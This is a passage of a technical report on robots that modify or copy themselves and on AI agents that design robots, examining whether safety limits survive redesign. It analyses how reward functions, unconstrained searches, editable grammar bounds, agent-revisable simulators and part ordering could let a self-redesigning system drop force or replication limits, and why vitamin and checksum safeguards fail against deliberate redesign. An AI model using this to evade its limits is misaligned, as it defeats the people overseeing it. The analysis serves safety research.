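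The definition of robot metabolism includes a more useful restriction, which is that nobody may supply a new type of part. A robot may still take in energy and existing types of parts, and may get help from robots made of the same components. As long as that rule holds, a Truss Link robot can't acquire a stronger motor, because none is available to it. But the rule is a condition of an experiment, and the people who supply the parts have to enforce it.

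### A robot that fitted its own hooks

Willow Garage deliberately gave its PR2 robot fairly weak arm motors, which were enough because springs carry the weight of the arms. In 2019 Takayuki Murooka, Kei Okada and Masayuki Inaba of the University of Tokyo presented a PR2 that tightened its own screws and used the same skill to attach hooks to itself so that it could carry more.

The researchers gave the robot the design files of its own body, which it used to work out the position of each screw. It then planned how to hold the screwdriver, including when to let go and grip it again. Ackerman (2019), in *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*, explains that some screws needed only a turn of the wrist, while others, in tight spots, needed an Allen key and many small turns with a new grip each time. The robot couldn't directly sense a loose screw, but it could detect that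 its pose didn't match the digital model, check its screws from time to time, or let a person point to the loose one. Some screws were out of its reach, so a full service would need a second robot.

People provided the tools, the hooks and the design data, and the robot planned and carried out the movements. The hooks didn't change the arm motors, so the inherent limit on the arms remained. But the researchers weren't testing that limit, and nothing in the task gave the robot a reason or a means to fit stronger motors.

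The hooks show how a robot can carry more without any change to its motors. When a bag hangs from a hook fixed to the robot's frame, the frame bears the weight, so the arm doesn't have to. The loaded robot is heavier, and the hook adds a hard, narrow part. Both changes would require a new calculation of safe speed, much like the one for a cobot with a heavier load or a narrower tool.

### Breaking off unwanted parts

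In *Robots that redesign themselves through kinematic self-destruction*, Yu and Kriegman (2026) built a robot that can change its body only by removing parts. They glued jointed leg modules together in various arrangements, many of them awkward for walking. The robot swung or thrashed an unhelpful module until the glue gave way, then moved away using the remaining modules. In one case this took three pushes and 12 seconds.

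They first trained a controller in simulation for each of eight hand-designed bodies. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favor those that earn more reward. A simulated joint broke when the bending torque on it passed a threshold of between 20 and 25 N·m. The reward at each moment was

r = s + 0.01·(d/l) − 0.2·|n − 2|

- s is the robot's average speed over the last five seconds, in metres per second.
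- d is the straight-line distance it covered in that time.
- l is the length of the path it took.
- n is the number of connections between modules that are still intact.

A single transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, was then trained on recordings from the eight controllers to control any body made from these modules. It uses only measurements of the robot's own joints and motion, without a camera.

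The last term of the reward, which Yu and Kriegman describe as a gentle penalty for losing modules unnecessarily, also penalizes a four-module body for staying whole. Such a body has three connections and avoids the penalty only by breaking one of them. The penalty for staying whole is 0.2, more than the average speed that robots reached in the later simulated tests. So for bodies of that size, the experimenters' reward already favored one break, and the controller found which joint to break and how.

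That choice seems to have mattered. The researchers trained a second controller on robots that lost a different module, picked at random, and it covered less distance on average across the eight training bodies. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.033, one-sided test).

The clearest gain came in simulation, on 100 new arrangements of four modules. Robots that could shed parts averaged 0.168 m/s over their best ten seconds, compared with 0.080 m/s for robots trained without that ability. The controller sometimes got stuck repeating almost the same action, so Yu and Kriegman cleared its record of recent movements whenever this happened. Without this fix, the average for robots that could shed parts fell to 0.131 m/s.

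Results on physical robots were mixed. Yu and Kriegman tested five bodies, with three trials for each method.

| Physical body | Speed when able to shed parts | Speed when kept whole | Successful trials when kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training body | 0.051 m/s | 0.053 m/s | 3 of 3 |
| Second training body | 0.022 m/s | 0.140 m/s | 3 of 3 |
| First new body | 0.035 m/s | 0.027 m/s | 2 of 3 |
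| Second new body | 0.037 m/s | 0.032 m/s | 1 of 3 |
| Third new body | 0.019 m/s | 0.008 m/s | 3 of 3 |

The robots that could shed parts did so and then walked in all 15 trials. They were faster on the three new bodies, but the differences are small and rest on very few trials. On the second training body, the robot that shed a part reached less than a sixth of the speed of the one meant to stay in one piece. In the three failures in the last column, the robot was meant to stay in one piece, but its own movements put enough torque on a bolted joint to break it.

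People designed the modules, glued the bodies together and set the reward. For the physical trials, they also built each training body in its reduced form by hand and recorded ten short runs of it as extra training data. Once a trial began, the robot needed no help. But it couldn't reattach a part, so each body had only one chance to change.

These trials had no safety limit, so they too show an ability to change a body without testing whether a limit holds. They do show that a robot can become more dangerous even if it can only lose parts. If a robot sheds a quarter of its mass and its speed rises from 0.080 to 0.168 m/s, as the average speed did in simulation, its kinetic energy more than triples. The robot would still meet a cap on its weight, but it would no longer be slow if only the extra module had kept it slow.

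The reward measured only speed, straightness and connections, so a part that slowed the robot for a good reason, such as padding, would have scored no better than a useless one. A designer who wanted the padding to stay would have to reward the robot for keeping it, or attach it too firmly for the robot to break off.

### Growing a sensor

*Receptogenesis in a Vascularized Robotic Embodiment* (Pankratov, Zinatullin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that gains a new sensor through a chemical reaction inside its body. The researchers, based in Estonia and Italy, printed a plastic moth with fine channels running through its body and wings. A pump fills the channels with a liquid containing pyrrole, which soaks about a hundredth of a millimetre into the plastic. Where strong ultraviolet light then hits the plastic, the pyrrole molecules join into a dark solid called polypyrrole. More ultraviolet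 light lowers the solid's electrical resistance, so a patch of it between two wires works as a light sensor.

Before the reaction, the moth's body did not respond to a weak ultraviolet test lamp. Afterwards, light on the new patch made the wings move. A heated wire of shape-memory metal drives them, and each flap takes 5 seconds of heating and a minute of cooling.

The robot needed human help to grow the sensor. A user had the robot filled with the liquid, an external lamp lit it for a minute, and a mask determined where the sensor would form. The researchers had already placed the gold wires for reading the sensor and programmed the wings to respond. Pankratov and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstration had one predetermined outcome. They imagine later robots that choose their own chemicals for a task, but their experiment did not include that decision.

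The new sensor didn't strengthen the wings, and the moth had no safety limit to test. The work is still relevant to monitored limits, which depend on sensors. The grown patches ranged in resistance from 200 to 2,000 kΩ, and both resistance and sensitivity rose with repeated use. Pankratov and colleagues welcome this variation as a record of what each robot has experienced, and they handle it by measuring how quickly the resistance changes. A safety controller with a fixed threshold would need a more repeatable sensor or a new calibration each time one formed.

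### Better software in an unchanged body

A robot can also gain abilities while its body stays the same. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (November 2026), Yang and Xu had a language model control a simulated six-jointed arm that moves objects on a table. The model and the arm stayed fixed, and only the rules and facts in the text that the model reads before each task could change.

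After each round of practice, a language model proposed new text based on the failures. The system kept the new text only if the arm passed at least three more validation runs than before and did not touch the table in more runs than before. No person edited the text during this process, although Yang and Xu redesigned the procedure between some of the runs.

The arm had to finish each task within 14 requests to the model. It succeeded in 42 of 99 test runs on unfamiliar kinds of tasks with the original text, and in 60 to 84 with the texts from five successful rounds of self-improvement. It had mainly learned to fit more movements into each request. Knowledge of its own body contributed little, and a description of the arm written by a person added only six successes.

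This experiment did include deliberate safety measures, and the agent could not change them. One was the rule about touching the table. Another was in the arm's control software, which refused to lower the tip of the gripper into the table. Both stayed in force throughout. Even so, the gripper touched the table in seven test runs, all of them with improved text. (With the original text, the arm ran out of requests more often, so it had fewer chances to touch anything.)

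Yang and Xu replayed all seven contacts and found the same cause. The rear of one finger sits 12 mm below the tip when the gripper points straight down, but the software reports only the tip's position. In six cases the agent had moved the tip to 12 mm above the table, which left the rear of the finger almost touching the table. As with the cobot that keeps to 0.63 m/s after picking up a 10 kg load, the limit was still in force but no longer protected against the actual hazard.

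They propose having the software that carries out movements reject any command that would bring any part of the gripper too close to the table, and keeping this check where the agent can't edit it. They have not yet tested this. The fix is sensible for an arm whose shape never changes, because an engineer can measure the gripper once. A robot that fits its own hooks or picks up another link would need a new description of its shape after every change. If the agent that made the change also supplied the description, a mistake in it could weaken the check without anyone editing the check.

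## Machines that copy themselves but depend on supplied parts

When a machine builds a copy of itself, a physical limit carries over only if the copy has it too. Around 2000, a group of nanotechnology researchers proposed a way to pass one kind of limit to every descendant. Engineers would design the machine so that it couldn't finish a copy without something that only people supply. Each copy would have the same design, so it would need the same supply.

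### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, set out the proposal in its *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology* (version 3.7, 2000), which grew out of a workshop in February 1999. The guidelines concern machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. Nobody has yet built one that copies itself, but the workshop participants worried that such a machine could multiply out of control if it ran on ordinary materials. The guidelines' first development principle is that artificial replicators (machines that copy themselves) "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

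The guidelines suggest several ways to build this in. A machine could need a fuel or part that doesn't exist in nature, or depend on broadcast signals to copy itself. Designers could encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. They could also give the machine a termination date, or run its control signals through the whole machine so that a piece of it can't work on its own.

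Freitas and Merkle, who had both helped to draft the guidelines, defend this approach in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) and go further. They call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design makes it unable to survive mutation or to evolve, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. They want the law to prohibit all other replicators. ISO's term "inherently safe design" has a different meaning. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom they quote, thought even the voluntary guidelines might be "a bit too cautious".

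Jacobstein's 2006 version of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* defines an autonomous replicator, which the safeguards have to prevent, as a device that contains both the equipment to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. Removing either one is enough to make the machine depend on people.

### A part the machine cannot make

Freitas and Merkle use "vitamin" to mean a part that a machine needs to copy itself but cannot make. Their design for a molecular assembler would need only a small supply. The device would build things from acetylene, which contains only carbon and hydrogen, but the tips of its tools would also need 30 atoms each of silicon and tin, or similar elements. These atoms would arrive in about a dozen special molecules during a copying cycle of a million seconds, or nearly 12 days.

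Products containing only carbon and hydrogen would need no vitamin, so an operator could withhold the vitamin and stop the copying while production continued. This is an advantage, since the factory surveys found that people defeat safeguards mostly because they slow down the work.

The supply also limits the number of copies. If each copy needs *v* vitamin parts and people release *S* of them, the machines can make at most *S*/*v* copies, however fast they work. If one machine starts with access to 1,000 parts and each copy uses one, the population doubles nine times, using 511 parts, and runs out during the tenth doubling, at 1,001 machines. Without the limit, 20 doublings would produce more than a million machines in about 230 days at the assembler's pace.

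Dependence on supplied parts limits how many machines there are, but not how strong or fast each one is. Like a locked charging room, this limit also applies to models that nobody has designed yet, provided they still need those parts.

A self-copying machine's need for a supplied part, or "vitamin", protects people only where the part is missing from the surroundings. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a gut bacterium from which engineers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacterium can live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but dies within 72 hours without it.

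A machine's dependence on supplied parts is also hard to remove, because making parts usually takes far more machinery than assembling them. One contributor to a Foresight Institute web discussion informally guessed that a machine that makes its own building blocks would need perhaps 100 times as much mechanism to reproduce all its equipment. Few engineers would dispute that it would need more. Freitas and Merkle think replicators that need no ready-made parts are unnecessary, harder to build and possibly a threat to public safety.

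### Instructions sent from outside

In the "broadcast architecture", the machine holds no plan of itself. A central computer works out each movement and sends simple commands to many small builders at once. Freitas and Merkle recount that Merkle called the builders "gutless wonders" because they could barely interpret a command to move an arm one nanometre to the left. In the assembler design, pressure pulses in the surrounding liquid would both carry the commands and power the mechanism. If the pulses stopped, the builders would lose both their instructions and their energy.

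A stray builder could not copy itself, because it stores no instructions for making a copy. But a builder carries out any command it receives, and Freitas and Merkle consider it an advantage that operators could quickly redirect the builders to make something new. The safeguard therefore depends on who controls the transmitter and what they send. Jacobstein's version of the guidelines recommends encrypting the broadcast, which would help keep outsiders from issuing commands but would not restrict a design program running on the central computer.

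### Copies that fail if the plan changes

The remaining safeguard is to prevent the machines from evolving. Evolution requires machines that multiply, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that the offspring can inherit. Self-copying machines meet the first two conditions by definition, so designers have to eliminate the inherited differences.

Encrypting a machine's plan can keep copying errors from producing slightly different machines. With a suitable cipher, one wrong character in the encrypted plan scrambles much of the decrypted one, making it useless. A checksum, like those that ISO 10218 requires for robot safety settings, can detect the error instead. Freitas and Merkle suggest that the machine could halt construction or mark itself for disposal if the plan's checksum is wrong. A good 32-bit checksum would fail to detect a random error about once in 4.3 billion times.

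John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded the theory of self-copying machines, preferred plans that list building steps to blueprints that describe the finished parts. A change to an early step can alter the whole result, which gives evolution more variation to act on. For the same reason, Freitas and Merkle favour blueprints as the safer choice.

Some errors do not appear in the machine's plan. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a badly built arm might build more arms with the same fault. Every checksum would still be correct, so someone would have to inspect the finished copy to find the fault, much as an integrator has to measure a cobot's contact forces and not just read its settings.

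### Cubes, trilobites and seals

Engineers have built robots that copy themselves, though only from ready-made modules. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a robot made of cubes, built in Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. Each cube is about 10 cm wide, with electromagnets on its faces and two halves that swivel against each other. A stack of four cubes bends over and puts its top cube on the table. The other three then fetch more cubes from two feeding points and add them to the new stack. One stack can't reach over another of the same height, so the new robot helps by standing itself up. The process takes about two and a half minutes, and people only have to refill the feeding points.

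The cubes also drew power through contacts in the table, according to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (Cornell University, 2005). So they depended on people for parts and energy, but not for instructions, because each cube carried the complete program for copying.

Lee and Chirikjian's *Robotic self-replication* (2007) describes a robot that assembled six ready-made subsystems into a working replica of itself.

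In *Robotic Budding* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported copying robots of two shapes from one kind of module. Lipson, now at Columbia University, is again one of the researchers. Each module has two triangular halves, two motorised joints, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. Three modules form a "trilobite" and five form a "seal".

A person steered the parent from a browser window with commands to step forward, turn left and turn right. The parent approached each spare module in turn until their magnets joined. Once it had collected enough, the spare modules folded into the shape of the offspring while still attached, and a pre-programmed movement pulled the two robots apart. The seal's offspring then made several turns on command.

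Each shape copied itself once. The operator judged by eye whether the modules had docked. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether an offspring can copy itself, so the experiment can't show whether anything passes down a line of descendants.

The parent robot kept all its original modules, so every motor, magnet and battery in the offspring came from the researchers' supply. A copy's physical limits, such as a cap on motor strength, therefore come from the supplier rather than the parent.

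Dependence is a shortcoming of these machines, like the magnets that limited the size of the Truss Link robots, and none of the teams chose it as a safety measure. Zhang and colleagues plan to remove part of it by replacing the human operator with sensors and automatic control. Dependence on modules will be much harder to remove, because a robot that now collects five modules would have to make components such as microcontrollers. The roboticist Aristides Requicha, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, remarked that the final act of copying may be trivial compared with making the components.

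### Robots in robot factories

Robots have also helped to build robots commercially for decades. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc makes industrial arms near Mount Fuji, in factories where its own robots do much of the work. Press reports in 2003 said the factories made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. In December 2022 the Swiss-Swedish company ABB opened a factory in Shanghai that also uses robots to make robots.

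The new arms are therefore successors, but people design them, and outside suppliers provide many of the components. The robots on the line follow programs and do not influence how strong the next model is. If a new arm has the same force cap as the old one, it is because people wrote that cap into a specification or parts list.

Makers of humanoid robots have forecast something similar for their own products. In February 2025 the Texas company Apptronik announced that the manufacturer Jabil would produce its Apollo humanoid and test it in Jabil's own operations, so Apollos might eventually help build more Apollos. The following month Figure AI said that its new factory could at first make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and that its humanoids would work on the production line. These announcements show only what the companies planned. Even if the humanoids do this work, they will build their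 successors only in the limited way that Fanuc's arms do.

### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

No robot has copied itself for enough generations to show how long a dependence on supplies lasts. Biologists have measured this in *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, by engineering strains that can't grow without a particular supplied chemical. To find how often cells escape this dependence, researchers typically spread a known number of them on plates without the chemical and count the colonies that grow anyway. If none grow, the researchers can only set an upper limit on the escape rate, and that limit depends on how many cells they tested.

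Strains with a single dependence escape fairly often. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* (2015) estimated one escape in about 71,000 cell divisions. In *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* (2026), Gonzalez-Lopez, Overly and colleagues made 18 strains and measured escape rates from about 2 to 29 per million cells. Most of those rates were at the test's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower.

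Escape is much rarer when an organism depends on a supplied part in several places. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential enzymes so that each needed a synthetic amino acid. One strain with two such enzymes produced no escapes in three days, at a detection limit of about 7 per 100 billion cells, but slow-growing colonies appeared between the fourth and seventh days. Improved strains produced none in 14 days, at a detection limit of 2.2 per trillion cells.

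A limit of 2.2 escapes per trillion cells still allows for escapes in a large population. An American guideline for laboratory work recommends fewer than one escape per 100 million cells. *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch* (2024) points out that a single millilitre of dense culture can hold that many cells. At that density, a 10,000-litre tank would hold a thousand trillion cells, and the limit would allow 2,200 escapes. The true number may be zero, but the test was too small to establish that.

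Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues, in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, ran the experiment most relevant to whether such a dependence survives across generations. They grew one of these strains for about 100 days, the last 90 of them in three parallel populations, while gradually reducing the supply of the synthetic amino acid. They observed no escape from the dependence, but the evolved bacteria grew normally at a tenth of the concentration that their ancestor had needed. A safeguard that relied on keeping the supply scarce, instead of cutting it off, would therefore have become weaker.

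These were laboratory cultures. In July 2026, *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains* reported that the same strain competed poorly in incubations that imitated fresh water, but noted that open environments are still under-studied.

### Random errors and deliberate redesign

The bacterial rates measure copying errors. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would remove the dependence, and most mutations do nothing useful. If escape takes several changes, either each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce or all the changes have to occur in the same cell. If a machine needed three independent changes to lose its dependence, and each occurred by chance in one copy in 100,000, all three would occur together in one copy in a thousand trillion. This is why adding dependences works so well against mutation.

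A designer who understands the dependence can make all three changes in one revision of the plan, so the intermediate versions never have to work. The designer can also learn from each failed attempt. The chance of success depends on the designer's aims, knowledge and access to parts. It can't be expressed as a rate per copy, so the bacterial figures can't be used to estimate it for machines that redesign themselves.

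Freitas and Merkle rely on much the same distinction. They argue that random faults are unlikely to turn a deliberately designed machine into another working one, because designers make large, coordinated changes and accidents rarely do. This is a good reason to expect their safeguards to hold against accidents, but by the same reasoning they offer much less protection against a system that can make such changes itself. A checksum detects departures from an approved plan, but whoever approves a new plan also approves its checksum. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most built-in controls.

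Whether a designing system would try to drop a limit is a separate question. If it did, a dependence on supplied parts would hold only if the system could neither obtain the part nor do without it. Today's robots depend on chips, motors and batteries that they can't make. But the Foresight guidelines called for a vitamin that exists nowhere in the machine's natural surroundings, and electric motors are on general sale. A system that can place orders can get a motor as easily as the bacterium can get thymidine in the gut. The dependence would limit such a system only if sellers checked who was buying and how many.

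## AI systems that design robots and order parts

A machine that copies itself from supplied modules gets its physical limits from whoever supplies the modules, but when software designs the next robot, the limits come from the design problem that people set. If the old robot could push with at most 50 N, the new one may keep, tighten or lose that cap, depending on what the software searches for and which designs it is allowed to consider.

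### A search inside a search

Engineers have long used computers to adjust a design whose general shape is already fixed, for example to find the lightest arm that can carry a given load. Co-design searches for a robot's body and its controller together. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than a hundred recent studies and describes the most widely used method as one search nested inside another.

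The outer search proposes a body. The inner search looks for the controller that gets the most out of that body, usually by reinforcement learning in simulation, and returns a score. The outer search keeps the bodies that scored best, varies them and tries again. In symbols, it looks for

ω* = the ω in Ω that maximises R(π*(ω), ω), where π*(ω) = the π that maximises R(π, ω)

- ω is a body, and Ω is the set of bodies the search may consider.
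- π is a controller.
- R is the score that a controller earns with a given body.

One of the survey's examples is a simulated two-legged walker whose body is defined by the width and height of each of its four leg segments. The outer search is a genetic algorithm, which recombines the best bodies and makes small random changes. The inner search trains a small neural network to move the joints, and the score is the distance covered. The leg sizes have to stay within 75 percent of the original ones, but nothing penalises a fast or hard swing, so the search keeps legs that swing harder if they cover more ground.

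Even a small change to the body can make the old controller useless, so the inner search typically trains a new one from scratch. A robot that moved gently only because of its controller therefore stops doing so after its first redesign, because the new controller uses as much of the body's strength as the score rewards.

### Where a cap can enter the search

Suppose a robot design's score is its walking speed in metres per second, and each extra newton of force its motors can deliver adds 0.002. The designers can build a 50 N cap into the score by subtracting a penalty for each newton above 50. If the penalty is 0.001, each newton above 50 still raises the score by 0.001, so the search goes past the cap. Raising the penalty to 0.003 makes each of those newtons lower the score, so the best design stops at 50 N. The cap holds only while the penalty is larger than the gain from extra force,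 and a new task can change that gain.

A hard constraint rejects every design that exerts more than 50 N, however fast it is. Below 50 N, more force still raises the score, so the search tends to settle exactly at the cap. An optimiser leaves no safety margin unless the constraint includes one, whereas a cautious engineer might stop at 40 N. If the simulator underestimates force by 10 percent, the finished robot pushes with about 56 N.

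The designers can also restrict the parts. A motor with a torque of 5 N·m pushes with 50 N at the end of a 10 cm lever, but with 100 N at the end of a 5 cm lever, and gears can multiply the torque further. A list of permitted motors is therefore a poor cap on force. It works better as a cap on power, provided it also limits the number of motors, because levers and gears trade speed for force without adding energy. (Springs can still store energy and release it quickly.)

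Finally, designers can write a grammar, a set of rules for putting a body together. If the rules allow at most eight legs, the search cannot generate a robot with nine, so it never has to reject one.

If a cap appears in none of these places, the search does not penalize a design for exceeding it, and ranks that design higher if it scores better. A limit that engineers respected out of habit could therefore disappear without anybody deciding to drop it.

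Wang and colleagues write that many co-design methods still run in "largely unconstrained settings". They are concerned about the quality of the designs, because an unconstrained search can produce a body that is too complicated for its task or useless for any other. They do mention safety as a constraint that designers could add, along with collision avoidance and motor limits.

### Designs from a language model

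*RobotDesignGPT* (Sontakke, Kumar and Ha, 2026) describes a system that turns the name of an animal, with or without a picture, into a jointed robot model. The system uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4o first lists the body parts and how they connect, then chooses a shape and a joint type for each. It is bad at placing joints exactly, so it gives only a direction, and ordinary code puts the joint where a line in that direction leaves the parent part. GPT-4o then compares a rendering of the robot with the reference picture and corrects the proportions, usually in three rounds. A person can ask for further changes, such as shorter legs.

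The system produced 20 creatures with 7 to 31 parts each, after an average of 2.15 rounds of human comments. In a survey, 44 people rated how closely ten of the creatures resembled the real animals, and the average rating was 2.93 out of 5. Motion-planning software made a kangaroo hop and an ostrich run on screen, but the team didn't build any of the robots.

The prompts limit the number of parts, the number of links in a limb and the symmetry of the body, but they set no limits to protect people. A force cap could not have been applied to the design, because Sontakke and colleagues left out maximum joint torques and mass properties. Whether the kangaroo is dangerous therefore depends on the motors someone later chooses for it.

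Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Bridging Language and Physics*, 2026) also trained a controller for each design, so they could test whether the robot did its job. Their system, AID-SR, designs continuum robots, which bend along their length like an elephant's trunk when motors pull on their tendons. The user supplies a short task description and a file describing the surroundings. Several GPT-5 agents divide the work: one proposes concepts, one writes the simulation file, one places the robot in its surroundings, and one judges whether the result makes sense. Between these steps, an ordinary program moves each actuator in the simulator and reports parts that collide, shake or fail to move. The agents can revise a design up to eight times. The average design cost $0.73 and took just under nine minutes.

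In a comparison test, none of the designs made without the simulator check would run. With the check, 96.2 percent of designs across 14 tasks passed, but only 26.7 percent could do their task after training. Success ranged from 79 percent for pressing a button to zero for brushing a wall with a controlled force. The team 3D-printed three of the best designs, all for catching or gripping objects, and the printed versions moved much as the simulated ones had. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so newer models may well do better.

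AID-SR limits contact force only in certain tasks, and these limits are unrelated to protecting people. In one task the robot has to enter a pipe, and the training reward penalises pressing too hard on the pipe wall. In the brushing task the reward favours contact forces within a set range. Both rewards shape the controller, so a body that passes either test may be able to push much harder.

The simulator also let a small actuator have a very large gear ratio without any extra size, weight or heat, and Chen and colleagues found that some designs had power densities beyond those of almost every real actuator. The weakness of real motors therefore did not limit the search, and anyone relying on that limit would have had it only when somebody tried to build the robot.

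### A grammar for robot bodies

*PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) uses a grammar to limit which robot bodies its search can produce. Seven rules add a torso, attach limbs, extend them with segments and so on. A body has two to eight legs with one to three segments each, and three numbers set the segments' length, their thickness and how far the legs may deviate from even spacing. The search samples ten bodies at a time and shifts its sampling toward the best 30 percent. It scores each body by how far it travels under a fixed, wave-like control signal. This avoids training a controller for every body, but the score only weakly predicts performance with a trained controller.

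Before simulating a body, the program applies five geometric checks: reach, ground clearance, total mass, the area enclosed by the feet, and the distance between the feet. About 7 percent of random bodies pass. The grammar guarantees the number of legs, but the mass budget is a hard constraint outside the grammar. None of the checks addresses harm to people, though a mass budget could if someone chose the limit with collisions in mind.

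Every body from the grammar was structurally valid, while edits that ignored the structure gave valid bodies in 0 to 82 percent of trials. Mild edits, and edits that kept each value within a sensible range, also always gave valid bodies. The grammar's average score was 0.411, compared with 0.397 for a standard general-purpose optimiser searching the same bodies, a difference too small to show that either was better. A valid body may still be unable to walk. All of this was done in simulation.

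Two of the tests are relevant to caps. In one, Debnath and Roy Choudhury added noise to the priorities that decide which rule applies when several could. At the highest noise level, the choice of rule changed in 12 percent of cases, but all 800 resulting sequences were legal because separate conditions on each rule enforce legality. A cap built in the same way could survive mistakes by the system that chooses among designs. In the other test, a hand-written generator with the same even leg spacing but no grammar met the stricter geometric requirements about as well as the grammar did, so stating the spacing rule mattered more than the notation used to state it.

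A grammar's ranges are numbers in a file. In the most successful version of the search, the program started with about a third of the range for legs and segments and widened it on a schedule. People had set both the schedule and the final bounds. A system with permission to edit the bounds could widen them further, and every body it then produced would still count as legal.

### Building the designs

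The most complete published test of AI-designed robots is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, November 2026). It gave four coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI an inventory of about 3,000 brick-compatible parts of 132 types. The agents had to design robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. Each robot could have a battery box, at most four motor outputs and up to four copies of one 3D-printed part designed by the agent. Each agent also wrote its robot's program, a timed sequence of motor speeds that uses no sensors.

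People hand-built every design that passed in simulation, making 135 robots in an estimated 240 hours. In simulation, when the agents were allowed a printed part, they solved 98 percent of the tasks at the easiest level and 48 percent at the hardest. On the real courses, 66 percent of the designs that had passed in simulation succeeded. When a robot failed on one of the two easier levels, its agent got a video of the failure and could redesign the robot. This raised the real success rate on those levels from 73 to 93 percent.

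The permitted parts set the limits on these robots. A validator checked each design against the inventory, and people built the robots, so an agent couldn't have added a fifth motor output. Torque was less fixed. In one case, spoked wheels spun uselessly against a ridge, and the agent replaced them with worm-driven wheel-legs, which crossed it. A worm drive normally trades speed for torque, so a redesigned robot can push harder with motors from the same inventory.

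After finding a design that worked, the agents also had to look for the lightest and the fastest one. Seeking the lightest design happens to favour a limit on mass, but seeking the fastest works against any limit on speed, which matters more than mass in a collision. These robots are small enough that this matters little, but the same two goals would be common for larger machines.

Nehme and colleagues also limited how far an agent could alter the test used to evaluate it. After a robot failed, the agent could change up to two parameters in its own copy of the simulator, add one new parameter and write up to 150 lines of code. The system accepted the change only if the robot then failed in simulation as it had in the video. The agent could therefore make the simulator more realistic, but it couldn't simply make the test easier for the failed robot. A safety check that a design agent can revise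 would need a similar condition, tied to measurements the agent doesn't control.

### Design search and self-redesign

None of these robots designed itself. In RoboBuilder, the agent ran on a computer, and the robot it designed could neither detect its own failure nor request a new leg. This report counts the redesigned robots as successors of a system that has no body.

Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*. They class most work on AI-designed bodies as design search rather than self-improvement, because the system works on one fixed task with a fixed scoring method and does not use the finished design in later tasks. They single out Auto-Robotist, which records design rules as it evaluates its robots and uses those rules to propose later designs. Such rules could in principle carry a safety cap from one design to the next, but the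 system derives them from evaluations of earlier designs, so the evaluation would first have to include the cap.

A robot that redesigned itself would have to work out that its body was the problem, design a change, get the parts made, fit them, and test the result. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists diagnosis, fabrication, integration and testing among the steps still missing. RoboBuilder partly addresses diagnosis, since its agents had to judge from the video whether the design, the simulator or the assembly was at fault, but people did the rest. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also warns that evolving bodies in simulation does not show that robots in use can redesign their own hardware.

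The robots described earlier that shed modules or fitted their own hooks had some of the missing physical skills, but they worked within designs people had made. Dong and colleagues also describe a robot that automatically swaps its gripper between steps of a task when a language model's plan requires it. The robot does not learn from the results which tool to choose, and it retains nothing between tasks.

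Some researchers want to close these gaps. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) anticipates agents that choose and modify their bodies as part of pursuing a goal. An unstated limit would be especially weak in such agents, because they would have a reason to change any part of their bodies that held them back. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) treats hardware changes as a longer-term aim and proposes accepting them only after simulation, software and physical safety tests. This rule is sensible, but its value depends on who writes the tests and whether the tests cover the old robot's limits.

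Dong and colleagues found little attention to safety in the work they reviewed. Their one example of safety during self-improvement is a system called ENPIRE, which keeps its safety limits fixed and counts every breach as a failure, in effect placing a hard constraint outside the part of the system that changes. They also point out that safeguards are difficult to maintain in the software around a language model, because self-improvement keeps rewriting it. Developers who can only reach a model over the internet can't retrain it, so that software is the part they control.

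### Choosing parts from a catalogue

When a design agent can choose from a catalogue instead of a fixed stock, the new robot's limits depend on how the agent chooses. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* for a small four-rotor drone and a line-following wheeled robot. The drone needed eight types of component, with 33 to 96 candidates for each, which gives over 77 billion combinations. The wheeled robot had over 21 trillion.

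In the simplest test, GPT-5.5 received the requirements and the catalogues and picked the parts directly. It did this 30 times, aiming in turn for low cost, high speed and high payload. Wilhelm and colleagues could not confirm that any of the 30 designs would work. Twenty-three broke at least one requirement, such as the power a motor needs, and the other seven used parts whose catalogue entries lacked necessary figures. An earlier study they cite found that language models also picked parts that were redundant, incompatible or nonexistent.

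In their own method, the same language model writes out the engineering problem as equations, constraints and goals. A person reads and corrects them, and a conventional solver then searches the catalogue. The solver's designs are certain to meet every written constraint, but the constraints can be wrong or incomplete. When a human expert wrote a separate model of the wheeled robot, only 7 of the 34 best designs from the AI-assisted model met all the expert's constraints. The two models differed most on how long the battery would last.

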